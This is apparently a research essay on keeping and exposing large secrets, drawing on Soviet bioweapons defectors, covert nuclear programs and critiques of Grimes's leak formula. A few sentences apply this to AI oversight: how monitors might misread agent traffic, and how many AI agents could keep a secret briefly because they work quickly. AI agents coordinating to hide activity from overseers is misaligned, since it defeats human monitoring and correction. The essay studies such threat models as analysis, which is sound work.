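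A good number of Western scientists therefore accepted the meat explanation for about twelve years. American analysts were right about the cause but wrong about some of the evidence. They said that soldiers had handled the outbreak almost alone, whereas Meselson and colleagues found that the military had taken little part in the public health work. An accident at a laboratory also didn't prove that there was a weapons program, because the treaty allowed defensive research. In 1981 an American working group saw a "high probability" that the Soviets still had some anthrax for use as a weapon, but called an active weapons program at Sverdlovsk only "possible".

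### Pasechnik's account

Pasechnik defected in late October 1989 while on a business trip abroad. He told Urban that he acted out of "disgust" with the work and a wish to help stop it.

Davis was one of the people who questioned Pasechnik. In Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis*, he says British intelligence already had "quite a lot of the bones" but lacked detail, above all about weapons. His heart sank at the first message about Pasechnik's information because it showed that at least part of the program was strategic, meaning its weapons could decide a whole war by killing civilians on a large scale. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the effort was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

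Davis blames the underestimate partly on what he calls nuclear blindness. After President Nixon ended the American germ weapons program in 1969, Western governments closed intelligence desks and cut budgets, and many officials came to believe that such weapons did not work. Even in 1979, the year of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, a senior British policy official described the biological threat as "nebulous".

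The British had specialists from different fields question Pasechnik over several months, and they brought in the Americans early. They could compare his account with the fragments of intelligence they already had. They could also inspect sites themselves, though this took more than a year to arrange. In January 1991 a small British and American team, including Davis, visited four of Biopreparat's sites.

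Their hosts had had plenty of time to clean. At one site the team entered a dark steel test chamber, and the staff said the bulb was missing or the switch was broken. When a colleague passed Davis a torch, a Soviet official seized his hand and would not let go for several minutes. The light showed heavy dents inside the door. Davis suspected explosive tests, but the hosts said workmen had hammered the door because it did not fit. At the Siberian institute, questions about smallpox stopped the tour for about an hour while the staff made phone calls.

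None of this was proof, as a captured weapon would have been, but it did test Pasechnik's account. He had described what such places were for, and the inspectors found equipment that matched his description. The explanations they were given did not account for that equipment, so they left more suspicious than when they arrived.

### Private protests

Western leaders kept Pasechnik's information to themselves. Five weeks after the defection, President Bush met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Malta and did not mention it. Bush was discussing the future of Germany with Gorbachev, whose power at home was slipping, and probably did not want to start a quarrel. Pasechnik's name did not appear in the British press until 1993.

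Officials in Moscow knew that the defector could reveal a great deal. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) publishes internal papers that show how they reacted. In December 1989 they decided to keep the old story about Sverdlovsk. In January the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that an investigation was under way and offering to exchange some information. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that an exchange would contradict every earlier Soviet statement that the country had never had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry withdrew the wording the next day, calling it unfortunate and ambiguous.

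The papers survive because Vitaly Katayev, who worked on the Central Committee's staff, collected them. They are now at the Hoover Institution in California. As in the Lohmann and Junkers affairs, someone the program did not control had the damaging documents. But they became public about two decades later, too late to help expose the program.

On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a formal protest about the program. (This is Hoffman's date, which rests on notes by the Soviet deputy minister who received the protest. Leitenberg puts it in March.) The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of arms industries, sent Gorbachev a history of the program that left out a good deal. Two days after that, the American secretary of state, James Baker, raised the subject with Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze in a limousine, with only interpreters present. Shevardnadze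 said he didn't think it could be true but would check. That August he used talking points that included the sentence "We have no biological weapons."

Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen such approaches up to July 1991, none of them successful. Politburo papers show that Gorbachev knew about the program while he denied it, although the military habitually lied to him as well. *Vladimir Pasechnik*, an obituary, reports that Alibek told American officials that Pasechnik's revelations had led Gorbachev to end the program. This gives Pasechnik too much credit. The leadership had been discussing the destruction of its stockpiles since 1986, while intending to keep everything else. Destruction apparently began in late 1989, about when Pasechnik left, but Russia later admitted that the offensive program continued until 1992.

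### Alibek, and what Yeltsin admitted

Pasechnik's defection gave Alibek a chance to look for an American program himself, though nobody seems to have planned this. The inspections that followed were reciprocal, and in 1991 he travelled to the United States with a Soviet team. Like most of his colleagues, he had believed that the Americans had secretly kept their own program. He found abandoned buildings, and he knew that Soviet intelligence had no other sites to suggest.

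Valentin Yevstigneyev, a general on the military side, had told subordinates in the group that they would lose their jobs if they found no evidence of an American program. Alibek reported that there was none. He resigned from the army in January 1992 and from Biopreparat in February, and fled to the United States with his family later that year. By then he had worked in the program for seventeen years and, by his own account, had long seen no conflict between it and his oath as a doctor.

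In February 1992, before Alibek defected, Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, told Bush that the American accusations were right and that the outbreak had come from an accident at a military site. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, when the outbreak occurred. In April he banned the program and promised pensions to the victims' families. In May he said publicly that the KGB had admitted the military's responsibility, and that the laboratories had moved to another region after the accident and continued their work.

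Pasechnik revealed the program to Western governments, but the official denials ended only after a change of regime. Alibek could give a fuller account because he had seen the whole of Biopreparat from its headquarters, while Pasechnik had run one institute. The Americans had Bill Patrick question Alibek, according to NOVA's *Interviews with Biowarriors*. Patrick had worked for decades in the old American program, so he was unusually well placed to notice an invented detail.

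Some of Alibek's claims remain in dispute. His memoir describes a 1988 meeting about putting germ weapons on long-range missiles aimed at American cities, and Davis also believed that such missiles existed. Leitenberg found no evidence of a germ warhead for them, and concludes that the delivery systems the Soviets actually had could not have reached the continental United States apart from Alaska. The plan Alibek heard discussed may never have become a weapon. His evidence on Biopreparat, where he worked, deserves more trust than his evidence on missiles, which another department handled.

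Yeltsin's admission also left questions open. In August 1992 the British and American foreign ministers wrote to their Russian counterpart that parts of the program seemed to be continuing without Yeltsin's knowledge. Russia agreed in September to open its military laboratories, but negotiations over the visits collapsed in the mid-1990s, and in 2014 Leitenberg reported that the three main laboratories were still closed. Yevstigneyev was promoted, and in 1998 he told a Russian newspaper that he had compared three explanations of the Sverdlovsk outbreak on a computer and that sabotage meant to discredit the laboratory had scored highest.

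### What a defection needs

Before 1989, many people tried to tell the West about the program. A doctor who had been in Sverdlovsk emigrated to Israel and told the CIA that the victims had inhaled the disease. Two dentists passed on what friends at the hospitals had told them. They were safe abroad, and intelligence officers listened to them, but they knew only about the deaths. Unlike Pasechnik, who had read the orders, they had seen nothing that could distinguish a weapons program from a careless vaccine laboratory.

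Thousands of people inside the program knew more than the émigrés did but stayed. Pasechnik described colleagues who were cynical about the work but saw no reason to leave a well-paid job. Some justified the work by believing that the Americans were cheating too, and some had never heard of the treaty, so they couldn't object that the work violated it. Alibek knew nearly everything about the program for years before he had a strong reason to act on it.

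A scientist willing to expose the program could do little without a way out of the country. When Urban visited Pasechnik's old institute in December 1992, a scientist whispered to him not to believe the director, who was denying its past even though Moscow had already admitted it to the United Nations. If someone there still felt the need to whisper in 1992, speaking up in 1980 must have been far more dangerous. Pasechnik's way out was a business trip abroad. Because his institute posed as civilian, it had reason to keep up foreign contacts, so its cover may have helped give him the chance to defect.

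A defector also has to be believed, and Pasechnik came at a good time. Davis and his colleagues had suspected a large program for years but had met with scepticism throughout the 1980s. They knew what to ask him, and his answers gave them what they needed to persuade their governments. If he had defected in 1979, he might have found no analyst ready to assess his account. An AI instance that reported on another would likewise need someone with the knowledge and time to check its report.

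Few people met all these conditions, which helps explain how a program with tens of thousands of staff stayed largely hidden for more than fourteen years after the treaty took effect. A fatal accident in a large city, satellite images and a decade of official accusations had not exposed it. An institute director who defected during a business trip finally did so, at least to the governments that questioned him.

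## Covert nuclear programs and foreign intelligence

A state that wants nuclear weapons has to produce plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which takes unusual plants, special equipment that often comes from abroad, and years of work. This gives foreign intelligence agencies more to look for than the Soviet germ weapons program did, since much of that work could be done in plants that looked like drug factories. American and Israeli agencies have been looking for nuclear programs for decades and have found many, some very late. They have also raised false alarms, and in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly over weapons that did not exist.

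### Ten states that hid

Most research on the spread of nuclear weapons has focused on why states want them. In *Seeking the Bomb*, Narang (2022) examines how states pursue them, and sorts the strategies of 29 states that at least seriously considered nuclear weapons into four types. Hedgers, such as Japan and Sweden, develop some of the capabilities needed for a bomb but stop short of building one. Sprinters, such as the Soviet Union, build one as fast as they can and make little effort to disguise the goal. Sheltered pursuers, such as Israel, build one while a major power tolerates it and keeps others from interfering. Hiders put secrecy ahead of speed, hoping to present the finished weapon as an accomplished fact, or at least to get far enough that nobody dares attack. The label applies only once a state has decided to build weapons, so a hedger with secret laboratories is not a hider.

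In Narang's theory, a state hides its nuclear program when its other options are ruled out. Such a state faces a serious threat, has no formal alliance with a nuclear power, and has enough agreement at home to go ahead, but others could stop it by force or sanctions and no major power will shelter it. Some of the 29 states changed strategy, which makes 46 strategies in all, and Narang finds that the theory predicts 40 of them. Switzer (2024), reviewing the book under the same title, *Seeking The Bomb*, considers the theory a useful rule of thumb rather than a testable statistical model. One of Switzer's complaints is that the theory starts with whether a state faces a serious threat, when a state that wants nuclear weapons has usually already decided that it does.

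Narang lists ten hiders, with approximate dates: South Korea (1970–1974), Pakistan (1972–1979), South Africa (1974–1979), Yugoslavia (1974–1987), Taiwan (1974–1988), Iraq (1981–1991), Libya (1981–2003), Algeria (1986–1992), Iran (1987–2003) and Syria (2000–2007). Only South Africa had a weapon by the end of its hiding period.

The list does add up to one success in ten, but some of the entries are debatable. Narang calls the Algerian case "highly murky", and it is not certain that Algeria wanted a bomb at all. Pakistan did get one. The United States cut off aid in 1979 because of its enrichment work, then needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan and stopped pressing, so Narang counts Pakistan as sheltered from 1980. But Narang also says that sheltered pursuers have never failed, and they include China, which left Soviet shelter in 1958 and finished on its own. If China's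 later success counts for shelter, Pakistan's should count for hiding, and the score becomes two in ten. Israel is awkward too. It appears as a sheltered pursuer from 1956, although it spent the next few years hiding the Dimona reactor from the United States. Counting Israel as a hider would make it three in eleven. (The book's total of nineteen states that actively tried for a bomb also seems to be off by one, since its table lists eighteen.)

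### What outsiders can see

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that a uranium bomb needs. Enrichment raises that share, typically to around 90 percent for weapons. A state can instead make plutonium in a reactor and chemically separate it from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing.

*Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, a 2005 study by the US National Academies, compares how hard it is to hide plutonium production and uranium enrichment. A reactor that makes enough plutonium for about ten bombs a year gives off some 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, and infrared satellites can detect it. The study concluded that plutonium production is practically impossible to hide. Enriching enough uranium for ten bombs a year takes about 10,000 centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to separate its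 heavier and lighter forms. But these need only about 10,000 square metres of floor and 300 kilowatts of electricity, so the plant could pass for a large commercial building.

Reprocessing plants are also easier to detect from their emissions than centrifuge plants. Reprocessing releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is very hard to trap, and the study cites an estimate that sensors could detect a small plant from more than 100 kilometres downwind. Centrifuge plants release very little. Inspectors who get inside one can wipe filter paper along a wall and test it for enriched particles, as they did in Iran, but they first need to know which building to visit.

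Procurement can reveal a program before it has a working plant, and a supplier with several customers can expose all of them. Iran and Libya both bought centrifuges through a black market network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Keith Hansen (2011), in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, describes how the CIA reportedly recruited a Swiss businessman to track the network and secretly disabled some of the equipment it shipped. In autumn 2003, after a tip-off, authorities searched a German-owned ship in Italy and found crates of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya had been negotiating with Britain and the United States over its weapons programs for months, and within two weeks of the search it let Western inspectors into its main sites.

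India's nuclear tests of May 1998 show how a state can suppress several signs at once. By then India was not a hider in Narang's sense, but it did hide the tests. In 1995 American intelligence followed preparations at the Indian test site, and President Clinton phoned the prime minister about them. India called off the test, but it now knew the Americans could see the site. In 1998 its engineers buried cables, hung camouflage nets, and worked as much as possible at night or when no satellite was overhead. They parked their vehicles in the same places every morning. The weapons scientists communicated in encrypted messages, and the CIA apparently failed to recruit anyone who knew about the tests. Some satellite images from early May may have shown unusual activity, but analysts were slow to examine them, and the first three explosions surprised Washington.

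Analysts can also misread a visible sign. In the spring of 1974, American analysts knew that India was drilling at the same site but thought it was looking for water or perhaps oil. India set off its first nuclear explosion there that May. Someone watching an AI agent's network traffic could make the same kind of mistake.

### How four programs came to light

| Program | What gave it away | When | What followed |
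|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Satellite images of a test site | 1977 | It closed the site and built weapons anyway |
| Iraq | Inspectors and defectors, after a lost war | 1991 and 1995 | Inspectors dismantled the program |
| Syria | Files on an official's laptop | March 2007 | Israel bombed the reactor in September |
| Iran: Natanz | Satellite surveillance, then an exile group | 2001 and 2002 | Inspections |
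| Iran: Fordow | Western intelligence agencies | 2009 | Inspections and more sanctions |

Syria nearly managed to hide a nuclear reactor, which the National Academies had just called practically impossible. For years, American and Israeli satellites photographed a large square building near the Euphrates. Nobody worried much about it, because it had no defences, there was no suspicious traffic, and debris lay all around. The building was a shell around the reactor, and Syria had left out the cooling tower and external cables that might have identified it. In March 2007 Israeli intelligence copied the laptop of the head of Syria's atomic energy agency and learned that the reactor was a replica of one in North Korea. Israeli aircraft destroyed the Syrian reactor on 6 September.

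The satellites had detected no waste heat because the reactor had never run. Narang estimates that Syria was probably weeks away from loading the fuel, after which bombing would have risked serious contamination. Waste heat, the most reliable sign of a reactor, therefore appears at about the time when stopping the reactor becomes much more dangerous. In the MIT interview *A look at how countries go nuclear*, Narang says that the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, came "within weeks of the finish line". That is true of the reactor, but Syria would still have had to run it and separate the plutonium before it could make a bomb.

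Israeli intelligence exposed the reactor through paperwork. Satellites had been photographing the building that housed it all along, but the images could not show what was inside.

American intelligence did not learn until 2000 that Iran's dealings with the Khan network were expanding. In 2001 it was watching the construction at Natanz, and some analysts concluded that Iran was doing something secret there. In 2002 an exile opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, publicly identified Natanz as an enrichment site. Iran then agreed to let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), from which it had hidden sensitive work for nearly two decades.

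Iran built its next enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Western agencies also found this one and kept quiet while they gathered evidence. In September 2009 Iran disclosed the plant to the IAEA, apparently because it had realised the secret was out. A few days later the American, British and French leaders announced it together. Fordow was not yet running, and exposure did not stop Iran from finishing it. The rock above the plant still protected it from most bombs. American aircraft attacked it, along with Natanz, in June 2025.

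Iraq had a much larger program in the 1980s, and outsiders missed most of it. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre but saw only the material and buildings Iraq had declared. The American target list included two nuclear sites when the air war over Kuwait began in January 1991, and inspectors found more than twenty after Iraq's defeat.

One reason was that Iraq had chosen an unlikely method. Besides centrifuges, it was working on electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. According to the National Academies' study, written years after this discovery, it is still highly unlikely that a state that can get centrifuges would secretly choose such a method, because it is much easier to detect. But to detect it, watchers also have to consider it possible. An Iraqi engineer who reached American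 forces in 1991 described the equipment, and that June inspectors photographed trucks driving off with it while guards fired warning shots.

Even then, Iraq withheld a good deal. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and a former head of the weapons programs, defected to Jordan. The Iraqi government feared what he would reveal, so it rushed to make its own disclosures first. It gave inspectors a huge collection of documents, which it said Kamel had hidden on his chicken farm, and admitted that in 1990 it had started a crash effort to make a bomb from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. Some of the most useful evidence therefore came from the government rather than directly from Kamel.

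South Africa's program was discovered much earlier but continued. In August 1977, a Soviet satellite photographed a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. Moscow alerted Washington, and Western governments demanded an explanation. South Africa denied that it planned a test and closed the site, but its essential enrichment plant kept running. Its bombs used a gun-type design, which fires one piece of enriched uranium into another and is simple enough to trust without a test. According to Narang, South Africa could have tested a weapon by 1979. It built six during the 1980s.

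The United States remained suspicious. According to the MIT interview, Pik Botha, then South Africa's foreign minister, told American leaders in 1981 that the country had expanding nuclear "capacities". But the United States had few concrete details, which Narang attributes to poor American intelligence coverage of the Southern Hemisphere and to South Africa's skill at obscuring what its enrichment plant could do. Neither superpower wanted South Africa to have the bomb, and it had no protector like Israel's or Pakistan's. South Africa was able to finish the bomb because it could give up the part of the program that outsiders had found.

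### Hidden stocks and human sources

A state that already has nuclear weapons and wants to hide a few has a far easier task than any of these four. The National Academies note that a house-sized building could hold hundreds of weapons. The building needs few staff, and instruments can detect radiation from even unshielded nuclear material only within about 100 metres. A satellite would probably miss the site unless the state guarded it conspicuously. The National Academies conclude that the "surest way" to find a hidden store is through human sources, such as someone who knows about it and leaks the information.

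The main alternative is to compare the amount of plutonium a state declares with inspectors' own estimate of what its plants have produced. Suppose the state has 100 tons, and the inspectors' estimate is within 2 tons of the true figure 95 percent of the time. If the state hides 0.4 tons, the gap between its declaration and their estimate will look like ordinary error in 94 percent of cases. If it hides 2 tons, its chance of escaping notice falls to about half. A state that wants to be confident of not being caught must therefore hide much less than the margin of error. But Russia and the United States have such large stockpiles that, according to the study, each could still hide enough material for several hundred weapons from this kind of check.

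After dismantling its nuclear weapons, South Africa opened its sites, production records and former staff to the IAEA, giving inspectors an unusually good chance to check how much material the program had made. They recalculated the enrichment plant's output day by day and found it consistent with the declared stock, to within 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA treats that amount as enough for a first bomb, so inspectors could not rule out from the records that one bomb's worth was missing, even with full cooperation and perhaps the smallest program ever to produce a weapon.

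Human sources, where they exist, have fewer limits of this kind. The National Academies expect them to be much more useful for finding secret production than hidden stocks, because production involves many more people. They are the best hope for finding stocks mainly because the other methods are so poor. The study suggests improving the odds with laws that require people to report violations to an international body and protect those who do. States could screen their staff for potential informers, but could never be completely sure that no one would inform.

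Taiwan's covert nuclear program ended in 1988 after a deputy director of its nuclear research institute, who had been informing the CIA for years, left for the United States. A human source also corrected an estimate of Israel's arsenal that years of surveillance had got badly wrong. According to Hansen, American intelligence thought in the 1980s that Israel had 20 to 30 nuclear weapons, but Vanunu's evidence pointed to several times as many.

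### The weapons Iraq did not have

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The Bush administration used these judgments to argue for the invasion of March 2003. Afterwards, American investigators searched the country, found no stockpiles, and concluded that Iraq had not tried after 1991 to restore its ability to make nuclear weapons.

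A human source was partly to blame. Such sources are the surest way to find a hidden weapon, but they can also give a convincing account of one that doesn't exist. An Iraqi in Germany, code-named Curve Ball, claimed direct knowledge of mobile laboratories for making germ weapons, but he had invented them. German intelligence handled him and largely kept the Americans away from him, which the British had not done with Pasechnik. Hansen reports that the CIA had serious doubts about Curve Ball's reliability but had not resolved them when Secretary of State Colin Powell used his claims before the United Nations.

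Analysts also misread procurement evidence. Iraq had tried to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA believed were for centrifuges. Specialists at the US Department of Energy correctly judged that the tubes were more suitable for artillery rockets.

Iraq's earlier success at hiding probably made both errors easier to make. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a state has a secret program. If watchers would find such a program 80 percent of the time, a search that finds nothing should cut the estimate to about 17 percent. If they would find it only 20 percent of the time, because the state hides things well, the same search should cut the estimate only to about 44 percent. After 1991 and 1995, analysts had good reason to think that Iraq hid things well. Kamel's defection reinforced this view, even though he had told inspectors, essentially correctly,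 that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons.

Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to keep fearing him, so he had a reason to leave it unclear whether Iraq still had a nuclear program. The program no longer existed, but the United States attacked on suspicion alone, as a rival may do in Debs and Monteiro's model.

The agencies were more careful with Iran. In 1992 Robert Gates, then director of the CIA, told Congress that Iran might have nuclear weapons by 2000, but it did not. In 2007 new information suggested that in 2003 Iran had stopped designing weapons and covertly enriching uranium. Before accepting this information, the agencies reportedly set up a separate team to test whether it was fake. Their conclusion was awkward for President Bush, who was taking a hard line on Iran.

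Hansen, who worked on such estimates in government, judges that American intelligence has assessed secret nuclear programs correctly more often than not. That may be fair about whether a program existed, but American intelligence did considerably worse at estimating how large or advanced the programs in Israel, Iraq and Libya were.

### Is one in ten a rule?

Ten cases are too few to estimate the odds precisely. If every state hiding a program had the same independent chance of getting a bomb, one success in ten would be consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true chance anywhere between about 0.3 and 45 percent. The cases also weren't independent, because the United States watched all of these states and some shared a supplier, so one informant in the Khan network could damage several programs.

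The figure counts states that got weapons, so it also shouldn't be read as the chance of keeping a secret. States can fail to get weapons for other reasons, and some get them after being exposed. Iraq kept most of its program hidden until it invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. South Africa got weapons even though its test site was discovered. Pakistan also got them after its program was exposed, helped by the fact that the United States had come to need its cooperation.

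Hiding may still be a sensible choice despite its low success rate. Hiders are mostly states that others badly want to stop and that no major power will protect, so they might have done even worse in the open. Leaders who are caught can also stay in power. Assad lost the reactor but ruled for another seventeen years, until rebels overthrew him in December 2024. Narang expects states to keep trying to hide nuclear programs and to get better at it.

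Unknown cases are a further problem. Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, another review of Narang's book, notes that the book covers only states that seriously considered nuclear weapons, so it cannot explain why most states never did. It also covers only states that outsiders know to have considered them. A government that started a small program and quietly gave up would be missing, even though it had kept its secret while failing to get the bomb. South Africa's place on the list owes much to President F. W. de Klerk's announcement in March 1993 that the country had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. If he had said nothing, such lists might still show South Africa as a suspected program and include no confirmed success for hiding.

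## How the number of people who know affects the chance of a leak

A secret gets harder to keep as more people learn it, but it is difficult to say by how much. The best-known attempt to estimate this is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), by the physicist and cancer researcher David Robert Grimes. To test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings, he supposed they were true and calculated how long the people involved could have kept quiet.

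### The formula

Grimes assumes that every insider has the same small chance, p, of giving the secret away in any one year, on purpose or by accident. He also assumes that a single leak exposes the secret, that insiders leak independently, and that nobody outside the group discovers anything.

The chance that one insider keeps quiet for a year is 1 − p. The chance that all N insiders do is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one of them leaks is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as the yearly rate of leaks and puts it into the standard formula for rare, independent events, known as a Poisson process. The chance L of exposure within t years is then:

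L = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N])

Here "exp" means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the outer brackets.

He estimated p from three exposed secrets, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached 50 percent by the time each one came out. The first was PRISM, an internet surveillance program of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed African American men with syphilis for decades without properly treating them. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, exposed it in 1972. The third was the use of unscientific methods at the FBI's forensic laboratory. Frederic Whitehurst, who worked there, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about the problem before making it public in 1998.

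| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

He used the lowest value, 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. At that rate, about one insider in 245,000 exposes the secret each year.

With that value of p, 30,000 people have a yearly leak rate of about 0.115. Over six years this adds up to 0.69, which gives a 50 percent chance of exposure. Grimes derived p from these same PRISM figures, so the result does not test the formula. For 1,000 people, the yearly rate is about 0.004, and the chance of exposure over ten years is 4 percent.

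The paper's abstract states that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable", but its formula does not support this. At the chosen value of p, a conspiracy of 1,000 people would take about 170 years to reach a 50 percent chance of exposure. The conclusion does hold for much larger groups. If all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak in 1965 had known of a hoax, the chance of exposure would have passed 95 percent in less than four years.

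### Two mistakes in the mathematics

Grimes also considered groups that shrink as their members die. His graph for 5,000 people showed the chance that the secret had come out by a given year rising to 38 percent after 29 years and then falling. This is impossible, because an exposed secret can't become secret again. A reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out the error three days after publication, in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. The formula works only if the number of insiders stays constant, but Grimes had put a changing number into it.

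Grimes conceded the point the same morning. That March, his *Correction* (2016) replaced the product of time and yearly rate with an integral, which adds up the rate as it changes. This did not affect the results for groups of constant size, on which his main conclusions rested. Under the corrected formula, about 1,328 people with an average age of 40 could take part in a single event and keep the chance of exposure under 5 percent for ten years, slightly more than the limit of 1,257 if nobody dies.

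The correction left in place another mistake, which also affects groups of constant size. A footnote in *lek in samenzweringsuitlekformule* (2016), an article on the Dutch sceptics' site Kloptdatwel, gives the exponent as −tNp. In a Poisson process, the exponent depends on the expected number of leaks per year, which is N times p. Grimes instead used the probability of at least one leak, which can't exceed 1. His formula therefore gives at most a 63 percent chance of exposure in the first year, even for a million insiders. The expected number of leaks for a group that size is about four a year, so the chance should be 98 percent. The two versions give nearly the same result for small groups.

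The ceiling applies per unit of time, whichever unit is chosen. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, counted in weeks instead of years and found that an imagined plot of about three million people would have a 50% chance of exposure within four weeks. Counting in years would have given about 36 weeks. If the exponent uses the expected number of leaks, the result is about three weeks with any unit.

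This mistake makes large conspiracies look less likely to leak than they are, so correcting it strengthens the case against a faked Moon landing. The disputes over p are more serious.

### Where the leak rate comes from

The highest of the three values of p is 60 times the lowest. A secret known to 1,000 people has a 4 percent chance of exposure over ten years with the PRISM value and an 89 percent chance with the FBI value. The science writer Robbins objects in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (2017) that three examples are far too few to extrapolate from. The journal's handling editor replied to nmrqip and other critics that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest.

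All three secrets also came out. The philosopher Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, argues that a larger sample of exposed conspiracies would not help, because those still hidden may differ in ways that matter, such as punishing leakers more harshly or choosing members more carefully. If PRISM was one of ten similar programs and the other nine stayed secret for the same six years, the leak rate would be about 6 in 10 million, a seventh of the value in the table.

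Grimes acknowledged that his sample might be biased, but argued that the true leak rate was probably higher than his estimate because his other choices strongly favoured the conspirators. He also pointed out that even small conspiracies such as Watergate had come out quickly. Watergate was also exposed, however, so it cannot show how often other conspiracies stay hidden. His other choices may well outweigh the bias, but nobody knows how large the bias is.

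The most important of those choices was to count whole organisations. For PRISM, Grimes used the NSA's entire staff of 30,000, which Robbins notes includes janitors. The number who knew could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. For Tuskegee, Grimes used the recent number of officers in the whole Public Health Service, and for the FBI he used the laboratory's modern staff. He knew these figures were too high. A high count makes each member seem more discreet, which lowers p and makes conspiracies seem easier to keep secret. But he also counted whole organisations when he applied the formula to the Moon landings and other theories, and there a high count makes a leak seem more likely. The philosopher Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, sees no clear reason why more than a few hundred people would have been in a position to expose a faked landing.

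An estimate of p must be applied to the same kind of headcount it was derived from. Ross calculates that, on Grimes's method, a conspiracy of 100 people would take about 7,327 years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure. That figure applies a leak rate per NSA employee to a count of only those who know the secret. If 300 people knew about PRISM, its exposure after six years would imply a leak rate of about 4 in 10,000 per person per year, and 100 conspirators would reach 95 percent in about 75 years. For the Soviet germ weapons program between 1975 and 1989, Grimes's original rate gives a 97 percent chance of a leak with the highest staff estimate of 65,000, and 6 percent if only 1,000 specialists could have exposed it.

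There is some reason to count more people than the conspirators themselves. Whitehurst had taken no part in the misconduct he reported, and Buxtun was an official who had learned of the Tuskegee study through his job. The philosopher M Dentith objects that such people were outsiders to the conspiracy, but Hagen replies that they at least worked for the institutions concerned. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that at least 90 percent of the whistleblowers it examined also worked for the organisation at fault. N is probably somewhere between the number of participants and the total number of employees, depending on how many employees could come across the evidence.

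### Leaks that fail and secrets that expire

A leak does not always expose a secret. In 2006 the technician Mark Klein alleged that AT&T was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also revealed relevant information. Hagen writes that the press reported Klein's claims and Congress took an interest, but little changed until Snowden produced proof. Buxtun had also tried several times to draw attention to the Tuskegee study. Another group, which included an employee of the Public Health Service, had sent an editorial about it to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, but nothing came of it.

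These cases disprove the assumption that one leak is enough, but they weaken the estimate of p less. Grimes estimated p from the dates of exposure, so it excludes leaks that nobody acted on. His estimate is therefore closer to the rate of successful leaks than to the rate at which people talk. The rate of successful leaks depends on the listeners as well as the insiders, so it could change even if the insiders behaved exactly as before. Pasechnik, for example, needed intelligence officers who knew what to ask.

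Hagen also disputes the length of the Tuskegee secret. The doctors deceived the men from 1932, so the secret lasted forty years, whether or not the study was ethical. Grimes started counting in 1947, on the view that the study became unethical only when penicillin was available and the men did not get it. Counting all forty years lowers p for this case to about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, below the value that was supposed to be the most generous. Hagen concludes that nobody can safely dismiss a theory just because it requires several thousand people to have kept quiet for four decades.

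That conclusion is right but limited, because one precedent shows only that such a secret is possible. Even with Grimes's own value of p, a secret kept by 6,700 people has a 34 percent chance of lasting forty years, so the case isn't very surprising. Tuskegee was also an unusual secret, because the researchers published their findings in medical journals and hid the truth mainly from the men they were studying.

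The formula also leaves out discovery by outsiders, as Grimes acknowledged, so it understates the risk of exposure. This omission is serious for weapons programs. A laptop revealed Syria's reactor, and satellites found South Africa's test site. If outsiders discovered programs at a rate of 0.1 per year, that alone would give a program a 63 percent chance of exposure over ten years. Adding 1,000 insiders at the PRISM leak rate would raise the chance only to 65 percent, so cutting the number of people who know from 1,000 to 100 would hardly help.

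Finally, Hagen takes up the philosopher David Coady's point that many conspiracies need only temporary and imperfect secrecy. Conspirators who are exposed after getting what they wanted have not failed. By Grimes's formula, a secret kept by 30,000 people that has a 50 percent chance of exposure over six years has only about a 1 percent chance over one month. AI agents can do work in hours or days that would take people much longer, so even a large number of them might need to keep a secret only briefly.

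Hagen notes a limit to this argument. Someone judging whether a decades-old conspiracy theory is true cares about exposure at any time, including after the conspirators have succeeded. Leak rates for secrets that had to last only a few years may not apply to secrets meant to last forever, because people may guard permanent secrets more carefully.

### When insiders do not leak independently

Grimes assumed that conspirators are mostly dedicated to keeping the secret, and inferred from this and other assumptions that leaks are independent. Ross replies that their dedication would make leaks rare, but not independent. Someone who has kept quiet for ten years is more likely than a newcomer to keep quiet for another year. A superior who threatens subordinates can also silence many people at once.

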